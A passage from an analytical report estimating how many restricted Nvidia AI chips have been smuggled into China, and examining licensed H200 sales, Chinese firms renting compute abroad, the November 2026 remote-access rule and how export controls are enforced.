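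Comparisons with tax evasion seem reasonable, but they allow a wide range of estimates. A tax authority can estimate how much evasion it usually misses by auditing a random sample of taxpayers, but BIS cannot audit a random sample of data centres in China. Public records don't help much either. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched trade data and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. That is less than one per cent of the value described in the Super Micro indictment alone.

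A single detection rate also assumes that large and small schemes are equally likely to be found. If investigators had found every scheme as large as Super Micro's and Megaspeed's but only a tenth of the small ones, the discounted total would be about 370,000 H100e, compared with 610,000 at a uniform rate of 25%. But a single undiscovered scheme as large as Super Micro's would add about 140,000. The number of very large schemes still undiscovered is probably the biggest unknown in the calculation.

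### Counting the sellers in China

The resale estimate starts with dealers in China, so it doesn't depend on the detection rate. Epoch multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each sells in a year, then scales the result up to account for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell restricted chips in 2024 and spoke to 11 of them. One vendor said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000.

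For 2024, the study assumes between 38 and 150 vendors, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. The geometric midpoints of these ranges are about 75 vendors and 1,600 chips each, which gives 120,000 chips. Vendors probably handle about 82% of the trade, so the total would be about 146,000. The simulated average is higher because a few very large vendors can outsell all the others.

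These inputs are barely more certain than the detection rate. The top of the range for sales per vendor is almost 60 times the bottom, and the range is based on what a handful of dealers told journalists. Dealers have reasons to exaggerate their stock, and several may advertise the same servers. The range for the number of vendors is wider for 2025, from 20 to 200, because fewer reporters counted them that year.

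The best evidence on quantities is a July 2025 Financial Times article, *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*. Its reporters examined dozens of sales contracts and company filings and interviewed people with direct knowledge of the deals. They found that Chinese dealers had sold more than $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips in the three months after the US government stopped sales of the H20. One seller, Gate of the Era, accounted for about $400 million of that. The most widely available chip was the B200, which dealers began selling in May 2025. Epoch converts the $1 billion into about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100e.

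If sales had continued at that pace all year, they would have come to about 96,000 chips. Epoch's estimate for 2025 is nearly three times as high, at 280,000. The figures are compatible because the newspaper counted only deals it could document, but most of the estimated trade is missing from even the best investigation of the market.

### Combining the two sides

The resale estimate is about 700,000 H100e through 2025, with a 90% interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch averaged this simulation with the one for diversion, which gave 530,000, and put more weight on diversion because it rests on indictments with specific quantities. Even so, the result of 660,000 is closer to the resale figure, because both distributions have a long tail of very high values and averaging random draws from them pulls the median up.

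Averaging also narrows the interval, because a high draw from one estimate is often averaged with a low draw from the other. This is justified to the extent that the two estimates' errors are unrelated. But five of the cases appear in both sets of evidence, and some of the servers that the Financial Times traced may be the same ones that prosecutors describe in the Super Micro indictment. The interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million is therefore probably somewhat too narrow. Epoch calls it "almost certain" that the real total exceeds 300,000, which seems a little strong when its diversion estimate alone extends down to 180,000.

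### Why CNAS and ChinaTalk arrived at lower figures

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published the first detailed estimate in June 2025. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. In October 2023, they had estimated a 50% chance that a concerted effort would smuggle more than 12,500 chips in 2024. Their later estimate was eleven times as high, mainly because journalists had since found brokers selling hundreds or thousands of chips at a time.

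The CNAS model includes two smuggling routes into China. In one, shell companies buy fairly small quantities from resellers and send them on. In the other, according to CNAS's summary (2025), smugglers set up real cloud companies in third countries, buy large quantities directly from server makers, and re-export part of the stock. The model weights each route by its likelihood and combines the two.

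As a check, Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese websites in December 2024 and found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for individual cards. Where sellers disclosed their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing. If every listing had the average stock, the total would be almost 100,000 chips. The researchers give this number little weight because some listings are probably fake, and buyers of large quantities would more likely negotiate directly with suppliers than browse a web forum.

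ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, extended the estimate to 2025 in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which puts the cumulative total at 452,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 193,500 to 1.345 million. Epoch dates this estimate to April 2025, but it uses the Super Micro indictment of March 2026, so it must date from then or later. Including the indictment raised the simulation's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

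Epoch has made the three estimates comparable year by year. Its figure for CNAS differs slightly from the published 140,000, but the difference doesn't matter.

| Estimate | Chips, 2024 | H100e, 2024 | Chips, 2025 | H100e, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 | 103,000 | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | – | – | 216,000 | 312,000 |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 | 159,000 | 280,000 | 480,000 |

Much of the disagreement is about which chips were smuggled. Epoch assumes that about 83% of the chips smuggled in 2024 were H100s or H200s and that most of the rest were the much slower A100. CNAS puts the H100 and H200 share at 67%. ChinaTalk used CNAS's count of 140,000 chips but treated each one as an H100. For 2025, Epoch estimates 30% more chips than ChinaTalk. It also assumes that about half were Blackwells, which makes its average chip about 19% more powerful, so its estimate of total computing power is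 54% higher.

The three estimates don't independently confirm one another. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch used the CNAS method and several of its ranges for the resale side. All three rely on the same few newspaper investigations. Policy writers also repeat the results. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), for example, cites an estimate of more than 450,000 chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025, which is close to Epoch's count of 466,000. A mistake about the typical Chinese dealer would affect nearly every number in circulation.

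### Evidence from the second half of 2026

Some later evidence suggests that the April estimate was too high. Its list of known cases includes about 50,000 chips that Nvidia could not find when it inspected Megaspeed. *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia has since visited more of Megaspeed's warehouses and says it has identified "substantially" all of the chips. If so, the discounted total of known cases falls from 153,000 H100e to about 109,000, and the estimated total at a 25% detection rate falls from 610,000 to about 435,000. But Nvidia has not said how many chips it found in the extra warehouses. It also told US officials that it had visited eight data-centre operators, two of which said they did not have Megaspeed's servers.

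Other reports suggest a higher number. Grunewald cites an article in The Information that relies on two people who know the former Megaspeed executive Alice Huang. They said she helped arrange at least $7.5 billion of shipments through Chinese companies, which moved about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China. That would be about half the chips in Epoch's central estimate. Some of these shipments may overlap with Megaspeed's purchases or with other known cases. If none did, and if all took place before 2026, the list of 157,000 chips would have covered at most 40% of the trade, which is consistent with a low detection rate. But two anonymous sources are weak evidence for such a large number, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any chips.

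The evidence in the Super Micro case also looks stronger than it did in April. According to Grunewald, the buyer was reportedly a Bangkok company whose servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts, while Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts of data-centre capacity. It would have been hard to use all the servers there, so the number smuggled is probably closer to the full 141,000 H100e than to half.

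Trade statistics can be used to check the estimates without relying on dealers or prosecutors. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. Smuggling would produce this gap, because the exporter has to hide the servers from Malaysian customs while the importer can declare them openly in China. In October 2026 Malaysia intercepted AI servers worth $12.2 million that had been declared as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). At the average price in the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion gap would correspond to about 100,000 chips, or just over a fifth of Epoch's count for all routes.

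SemiAnalysis's *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) finds a much larger gap in 2026, this time between Taiwanese and Chinese records. China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China. Taiwan records the country to which it ships a server, whereas China records the country that made it, so a server that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and on to China appears in Chinese statistics as Taiwanese. The Malaysian gap may therefore miss many servers, since Chinese customs could have listed them under Taiwan.

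The category includes ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China. Nanos and colleagues argue that many of the servers in it must be AI servers, because those arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far more than an ordinary server. They value these shipments at about $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 each, that would buy 27,500 servers, or about 500,000 H100e if every server held eight B300s. The real figure could be much lower, because some of the machines are ordinary servers and the Chinese records may include H200s that the US government licensed. It could also be higher, since the firm believes the largest flow consists of chips re-exported from the United States.

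The same article estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China total more than 1.5 gigawatts. At 14 kilowatts per eight-chip server, that would power about 860,000 B300s, or almost 2 million H100e. Cooling and older, less efficient chips would lower the number, perhaps by a lot. Even so, the 1.5-gigawatt figure suggests a total near or above the top of Epoch's interval, though it includes most of another year of smuggling. SemiAnalysis sells the underlying data to subscribers, so outsiders can't easily check the figure.

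These numbers are hard to reconcile with the best-known forecast for 2026, in which Grunewald expected smuggling to fall to about 20,000 B300-equivalents that year, with an interval from 2,000 to 100,000. At 2.3 H100e per B300, his central figure is about 46,000 H100e, less than a tenth of Epoch's estimate for 2025. The forecast made sense if Chinese companies could buy H200s legally, because few would then pay a broker to smuggle chips. He assumed that licensed H200s would provide about 60% of the computing power China acquired in 2026, which would have required more than 400,000 chips.

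He estimated that only about 40,000 had entered mainland China by November, so the main reason to expect less smuggling had disappeared. If even a fifth of the $11 billion in the trade data represents smuggled AI servers, the flow in 2026 was about twice his central forecast. That forecast now looks too low, although the prosecutions of several large networks may have kept smuggling below the level implied by the trade data at face value.

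### What black-market prices reveal

Smuggled chips cost more than legal ones, but reports differ on by how much. Epoch expects resale prices to be 1.5 to 2 times what the server maker charges. One broker on its list sold about $50 million worth of hardware for $103 million, and another sold $180 million worth for $230 million, a mark-up of only 28%. Grunewald and Fist found that in 2024 smuggled chips were "not substantially more expensive" than chips bought legally in the United States, and that they arrived within weeks. The reports disagree partly because they compare against different prices, since American customers often pay resellers more than the server maker charges.

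More recently, black-market dealers were asking roughly $330,000 for a server with eight H200s, according to a South China Morning Post report cited by Tom's Hardware. That was 50% more than the price Nvidia had set for China, which implies a lawful price of about $220,000.

If the controls stopped nearly all smuggled chips, the few that got through would be very expensive, so a mark-up of 50% suggests that the controls don't stop that many. Beyond that, it is hard to tell from the mark-up how tightly the controls bind, because the price covers the cost of smuggling as well as scarcity. Smugglers have to pay for brokers, shell companies and repacking, and cover the risk of losing a shipment. If a smuggler can always get another server by paying these costs again, the price will stay near the same level whether 50,000 or 500,000 chips enter China in a year.

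A low price might also reflect weak demand. In 2024 Chinese companies could buy H20s legally, so many of them had less reason to look for H100s. A high price could partly reflect Chinese rather than US enforcement. Tom's Hardware links the high price of H200 servers to Beijing's order that customs officers hold H200s at the border, which made smuggled ones riskier to import.

The controls may hold back a frontier developer much more than the mark-up on one server implies. A cluster of 20,000 H200s needs 2,500 eight-chip servers, which would cost $825 million at the black-market price and $550 million at the legal one. A large technology company could afford the extra $275 million, but it would have more trouble finding a dealer who could deliver 2,500 matching servers on schedule, with the networking equipment to connect them. According to ChinaTalk, Nvidia would not service such a cluster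 when its chips failed, and it is still unclear how well other engineers could repair them.

Quartz reported that Chinese companies planned to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in about three dozen data centres in China's western deserts, although the US government had not granted licences for any of the chips. That averages about 3,000 chips per site, which is too few for frontier training unless the operators link the sites. The plans are weak evidence that the chips were delivered, since a developer may announce a data centre to attract money or cheap land long before it has a supplier.

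Frontier developers can also rent smuggled chips inside China. According to Chinese financing documents that Bloomberg reported and Grunewald cites, Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers that belong to a drone distributor. The distributor had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the documents. If they are accurate, chips first sold to scattered, unlikely buyers can still reach one of China's leading developers.

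### Nvidia's denials

Nvidia long maintained that there was no sign of large-scale smuggling. Jensen Huang said as late as May 2025 that he saw no evidence of AI chips being diverted to China. In other public statements from that period, the company said that it insisted that its partners comply with export controls and, as Grunewald and Fist quote it, that illicit trade "would be a burden on our business, not a benefit".

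By October 2026 Nvidia had moved from disputing the evidence of smuggling to disputing its scale. Lava, an Israeli security firm, had found 32 B300s in the network of China Telecom, a state-owned operator, but could not tell where they were located. Nvidia responded that smuggling was "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Earlier that month US officials had reportedly pointed to gaps in Nvidia's checks on its customers (Dent, 2026, *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*).

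The phrase is not absurd when smuggling is compared with Nvidia's worldwide sales, since Epoch's central estimate is only about 3% of the world's AI computing power. But the same chips provide about a third of the AI computing power in China, which is the share that matters for export controls. They also roughly equal all the computing power that xAI, a leading American AI developer, had at the end of 2025.

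On 3 December 2026 Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," as quoted in Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). He also said that he had probably become aware of possible smuggling around 2025, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026). In 2025 he had said there was no evidence of smuggling.

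Nvidia now makes a narrower claim. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, says he believes the company never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting or would divert them. This could be true even if the highest estimates of smuggling are correct, because most diversion happens after Nvidia's sale. Investigators can test the claim against Nvidia's emails and audit files, since it concerns what the company knew.

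Nvidia could do more than anyone else to narrow the range of estimates, because it knows how many chips it made and which server makers received them. Senators repeatedly asked Huang how many had gone to Megaspeed, and he gave no clear answer. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argues that investigators should now work with Nvidia and all its customers to find out how many chips went to each data centre in Southeast Asia and elsewhere.

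## Licensed sales and computing power rented abroad

Chinese developers can use American-designed chips without smuggling them. Nvidia has sold some chips to China with the US government's permission, and data centres in Southeast Asia and elsewhere have rented others to Chinese customers. With few restrictions, either route could supply more computing power than smugglers have. Smuggling would be almost the only way for China to get more American computing power if both routes closed.

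### The H20

Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just under the limits that BIS set in October 2023. Besides chips that reached the main TPP threshold of 4,800, BIS controlled weaker data-centre chips with either a TPP of at least 2,400 and a performance density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 3.2. The H20 performs 296 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, just below the 2,400 limit. Its die is as large as the H100's, so its performance density is only about 2.9, below the 3.2 limit.

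By TPP, an H20 equals 0.15 of an H100. But Nvidia didn't cut back the memory, and the H20 reads data at 4 terabytes per second, slightly faster than an H100. A chip that generates text for users spends much of its time waiting for data from memory, so the H20 is better at inference than its H100e value suggests. Training depends more on arithmetic, so 0.15 is more accurate for it.

Nvidia sold almost $18 billion worth of H20s. At $12,000 each, that is roughly 1.5 million chips, with the computing power of about 220,000 H100s. This is about a third of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought in by the end of 2025. Smuggled chips had an even larger advantage for frontier training, because a developer would need almost seven H20s, with extra links between them, to replace one smuggled H100.

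The US government stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July, but Chinese customers did not return in large numbers. At the end of July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip, and officials then discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia reported only about $50 million in H20 sales for the quarter that ended in October 2025.

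### Licences for the H200

The H200 counts as one H100e because it has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, though its memory is larger and faster. After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, Donald Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

Under the January 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the exporter must certify that Chinese orders will not make American customers wait longer for chips or take factory capacity from them. Total shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number that customers in the United States have received. The buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and the exporter must give BIS a list of remote users from China, Russia and six other places.

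Case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia must bring the chips to America before sending them to China. The US government collects a 25% tariff when they arrive, and an independent American laboratory tests a sample to confirm their specifications. BIS still presumes it will deny licences for H200s shipped to China from any other country, and for those a Chinese company wants to install at its own sites abroad. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, therefore has a better chance of getting a licence for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Malaysia.

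Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. Each may buy up to 100,000 chips, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. If all ten are licensed for the maximum, the total is a million H100e, more than Epoch's central estimate for all smuggling through 2025.

Deliveries fell far short of that. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached the mainland and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). By then BIS was licensing a wider group of buyers (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). Kessler pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia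 H200 Exports to China*.

Much of the delay came from Beijing, which wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology. In July officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training but should give priority to Chinese chips for inference. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips, according to a report cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August, and by November several large internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 10,000 H200s can perform about 3 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, enough for a serious training run but less than a third of 10^26.

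The published figures for the H200 refer to different stages between a US licence and a working server in China.

| Stage | H200s | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| US licences | Up to 1,000,000 | Ten buyers, at the maximum that James gives |
| Chinese approvals expected in July | Under 200,000 | Press report cited by AsiaOne |
| Waiting in Hong Kong, early November | About 600,000 | Two people cited by AsiaOne |
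| Licensed sales, late July to late October | About 87,000 | Nvidia's revenue, at $27,500 per chip |
| In mainland China by November | About 40,000 | Grunewald's estimate |

The Hong Kong figure of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper products (the generation that includes the H200) to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At the lawful price of about $220,000 per eight-chip server, that is about 87,000 chips, whereas 600,000 would cost more than $16 billion. Earlier sales can't make up the difference if Kessler was right in July. Perhaps Nvidia or its partners still owned most of the stock, some of it came through other channels, or the two sources were wrong. Nvidia's revenue is the stronger evidence, and it is consistent with Grunewald's estimate of 40,000 chips on the mainland.

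Some licensed chips are waiting in Hong Kong. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the chips can go there, but they still need Beijing's approval to enter the mainland. Most of them must stay in Hong Kong, which does not have enough electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. At about 10 kilowatts per eight-chip server, 600,000 H200s would draw 750 megawatts before cooling.

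On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive since Huang resigned that month, said the company was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper products to China. She did not say why or whether sales would resume. Licensed H200 sales have therefore stopped for now, after Nvidia delivered perhaps a tenth of what the US government may have approved.

Black-market prices rose sharply while companies waited. By the end of October a dealer in mainland China was asking more than 6 million yuan, roughly $900,000, for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. AsiaOne attributes these figures to a single person. If that price is typical, smuggled H200s now cost about four times the lawful price, and the 50% mark-up in earlier reports is badly out of date. Chinese buyers would be unlikely to pay so much if smugglers could bring in unlimited numbers of chips.

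Chinese companies have also turned to a weaker chip that complies with the export rules. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a combined list price above $35 billion. A card below the main threshold has at most 0.3 of an H100's TPP, so the order could be worth up to 900,000 H100e if Nvidia delivers all of it, though the real figure is probably well below that. Such cards usually lack the fast links that large training runs need, so the companies would mostly use them for inference, which could free better chips for training.

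### Renting chips in another country

A Chinese developer usually rents chips abroad from a local cloud company, which buys the servers and installs them in a country such as Malaysia. The developer or its foreign subsidiary signs a contract for part of the data centre. The developer's engineers send their training data and code there, log in from China to run the training, and download the finished model, which is only a large file.

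Moving data to servers rented abroad can be difficult. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur, each with a suitcase of 15 hard drives, because sending the data over the internet would have taken months. Their company had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre. At eight chips per server, that would be about 2,400 chips, enough to train a substantial model but far fewer than in a frontier cluster.

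US law generally allowed Chinese developers to rent computing power abroad because they received a service and the hardware stayed where it was. In 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity over a network is not subject to its export rules, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In May 2025 BIS warned cloud companies that they might need a licence if they knew a Chinese customer was training a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, but this warning did not apply to ordinary commercial models.

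This left a gap in the controls. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore needed a licence to buy even one H100, but it could rent 20,000 of them from another company without a licence.

Large Chinese developers used the gap. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in Southeast Asian data centres, while DeepSeek mostly trained in China on chips it had bought earlier. Chinese internet companies have also been building data centres in the region for the past two years, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply*.

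There is less public evidence on how much computing power Chinese customers rent abroad than on smuggling, because lawful rentals don't lead to indictments and the contracts are usually private. Nvidia counted about 86,000 GPUs at the sites of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. If Chinese customers used all of them, Megaspeed alone supplied the equivalent of between 86,000 and 200,000 H100s, depending on how many of the GPUs were Blackwells. A few companies of that size would together supply an amount comparable to Epoch's estimate for smuggling.

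A rented chip is also likely to be more useful to a frontier developer than a smuggled one. The data center's owner can order thousands of matching servers, connect them properly and get Nvidia's help when they fail. But the developer renting them can lose access quickly. Chinese AI companies seem to have recognized this risk in early November, when they tried to reserve more Nvidia capacity abroad as the scandal over Huang made new restrictions look likely, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026).

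### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The new control, section 744.24 of the export regulations, took effect a week later. It requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips if the supplier knows that they will go into a data centre, in any country, that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. A company also counts if its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. BIS will review applications case by case, so it could still allow some large rentals.

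The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote the control to follow chips after delivery. If a Malaysian data centre first serves local banks and later rents a large cluster to Alibaba, BIS says that the data centre's owner, its operator or whoever makes the transfer needs a licence at that point. Morrison Foerster adds that this applies even to someone who took no part in the original sale. A supplier also cannot avoid the control by putting American chips in a foreign-made server with little other US content.

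An operator can't stay under the limit just by dividing a cluster between buildings. The limit applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and copy data between them as one system. It is less clear whether ten unrelated Chinese customers who each use 500 H100s in one data centre would be counted separately or together, because BIS refers to access for "an entity" while Morrison Foerster writes of "companies".

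Commercial recommender systems are exempt. These programs choose which products a shop displays or which video an app plays next, and BIS considers them less of a security threat. The exemption is especially useful to ByteDance, whose main business depends on recommendations.

Data centres that already served large Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". Ninety days is long enough for a large training run. A Chinese company already renting 20,000 B300s could perform about 1.4 × 10^26 operations in that time, at 40% utilization of the chips' 16-bit speed. Companies that only reserved capacity in November may have gained little, because the grace period covers services that a data centre was already providing.

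### How much training fits under the threshold

The threshold equals about 760 H100s. Each performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and 90 days is 7.8 million seconds. With 40% utilization the total is

760 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 operations

A run of 10^26 operations would take this cluster more than ten years. Training with 8-bit numbers could roughly halve the time, which would still be far too long for a frontier developer.

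Under the limit, a Chinese start-up can still rent enough computing power without a licence to train a model that was impressive not long ago, or to run one for a good number of customers. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 37 billion parameters active for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, or 3.3 × 10^24 operations in all. The 760 H100s could do that in just over four months.

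The threshold is tighter for the B300 because TPP counts the chip's 4-bit speed. It allows about 220 B300s, or 28 eight-chip servers. At 16 bits, these would perform only about 1.5 × 10^24 operations in the same 90 days.

### Ways around the rule

A developer could rent 700 H100s from each of 30 unconnected data centres and have 21,000 chips without exceeding the limit at any of them. It could not easily train one large model on them, because connections fast enough for that would probably make the sites count as "linked". Splitting work across sites is much better suited to jobs that need little communication between chips, such as serving customers, testing small models or generating practice data for a larger one. These jobs take a lot of a developer's computing power, so moving them abroad would leave more chips in China for the main training run.

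Hiding the tenant is probably the easier way to rent a large cluster. The rule depends on what the supplier and the data centre know about their customer, so a Chinese developer could rent through a company with local directors and an offshore parent. The employer of the engineers in the Journal's report did something like this even when renting was lawful. At the data centre's request, it set up a Malaysian company with three Malaysian directors.

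BIS partly expected this. The control covers indirect access, and data centres must check who owns or controls their customers. Under export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so an operator who deliberately avoids asking gets little protection. But the operator has a commercial reason to accept a plausible answer, as Super Micro's salespeople allegedly did. Inspectors would also have a harder job than in a smuggling case, where they can count the servers in a warehouse, because a server rented by a Chinese developer looks the same as one rented by a local bank.

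The recommender exemption creates a similar problem, because the same chips can switch between ranking videos and training a language model. An operator that rents out whole machines may not be able to see what runs on them. Steady use of thousands of tightly connected chips for weeks would look more like training, but detecting that pattern would require the operator to keep records and someone to check them.

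The rule has little or no reach over other chips. A data centre abroad could install Huawei's chips and rent them to anyone willing to use them. An operator that already has all the Nvidia chips it needs may not much fear "future export restrictions". The rule may also be hard to apply to data centres inside the United States, because it covers exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, and an American cloud company that buys servers from an American factory may do none of these.

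For now, Nvidia's caution may matter more than these gaps. In late November the company reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Shipping AI Servers To Four Southeast Asian Nations* (2026). Yicai Global describes the suspension as temporary. While it lasts, companies that rent out computing power in those countries can't add much capacity for Chinese or other customers.

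### The dispute over past rentals

Data-centre companies and their lawyers object to BIS's account of what the law required before November. Morrison Foerster says the rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that Chinese companies used remotely. If exporters needed a licence for those data centres all along, some suppliers could face penalties for deals their lawyers had approved.

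BIS calls the new control a "logical extension" of the existing ones, which it says already require a licence to export advanced chips "for" companies with headquarters in China. Read broadly, that could include chips that a Malaysian company bought to rent to Alibaba. The advisory opinions support a narrower reading. Wiley Rein says that US export controls did not previously bar data centres from providing remote access, and that the new rule narrows BIS's old position without abandoning it entirely. In January 2026 the House of Representatives also passed a bill to bring remote access under export-control law, which would have been less necessary if the law had clearly covered it already.

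The industry seems to have the stronger argument on ordinary rentals, since BIS twice told companies that its rules did not cover selling computing capacity. The industry's case is weaker where a supplier built a data centre for one Chinese customer, who chose the chips and rented all of them, because that is close to buying the hardware and leaving it abroad.

The Treasury Department and the National Security Council, rather than BIS, wrote the rule's text, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said he had never seen that happen with a BIS rule. The outside drafting may help to explain the rule's friction with BIS's earlier opinions.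 Companies can comment until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster advises them to focus on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked sites.

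## What enforcement catches and what it misses

Sellers, inspectors, customs officers and prosecutors all have some chance of stopping a diverted server. Since November 2026 American officials have also had to approve many sales to Southeast Asia in advance, and Congress is close to requiring a way to check where exported chips are. These safeguards differ in what they check and how hard they are to fool.

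### Screening by sellers

Sellers screen customers before anything ships and pay for the screening themselves, so it costs the government little. A server maker or distributor collects the end-user statement and checks who owns the customer and whether its finances and data centres fit the order.

Screening has stopped at least one large order. US prosecutors allege that in October 2023 three men tried to buy 750 servers for $170 million, using false certificates that named buyers in Thailand. About 600 of the servers contained chips that needed a licence for China. At eight chips per server, that is about 4,800 chips, more than in the Hao Global and ALX cases combined. Gerut (2026) reports in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* that an unnamed company's compliance controls blocked the purchase and that a later attempt to buy 500 servers also failed.

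But a refused customer can try another seller. These three men were not arrested until March 2026, more than two years after the first order. Grunewald and Fist suggest that BIS use its existing powers to require a notification whenever a controlled chip is exported, re-exported or sold to a new owner. BIS would then have its own record of buyers, instead of relying on each seller to notice something odd about one order.

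The seller's own salespeople can also undermine screening, as they allegedly did at Super Micro. Larger fines would give managers a reason to listen to their compliance staff. In February 2026 BIS announced a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, for illegally shipping $126 million worth of machines to China. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told Congress that BIS's penalties had risen from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. The settlements he listed concerned chipmaking machines, design software and other electronics. His only example involving AI servers was the indictment of the three men in the Super Micro case, so server makers have yet to see a comparable fine.

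BIS has also become less helpful to companies that want to comply. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) notes that government training and outreach have slowed while fines have grown. The slowdown probably matters more to a small distributor in Kuala Lumpur than to Nvidia, which can afford its own export lawyers.

### Inspections and the people who carry them out

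Manufacturers and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) both inspect buyers. In a BIS end-use check, an official visits the foreign company before or after delivery to confirm that it is a real business and that the goods are where they should be. The *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) describes these checks as a critical element of the bureau's work. Export control officers posted abroad do many of them.

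An inspection can establish whether the servers exist, which paperwork cannot. The visits to Megaspeed seem to have been useful, but Megaspeed had already imported billions of dollars' worth of chips by the time Nvidia cut it off.

The dummy servers in the Super Micro case allegedly worked because inspectors relied on labels and appearances and the buyer had time to prepare. An inspector could make this deception much harder by switching on a random sample of machines and reading the identity stored in each chip. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compares chip audits with nuclear inspections and argues that they should be random or at very short notice, so that a buyer can't rearrange a site beforehand. BIS can't carry out such inspections everywhere, because its officers have no general right to enter buildings in other countries and need the cooperation of the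 buyer and usually of the local government.

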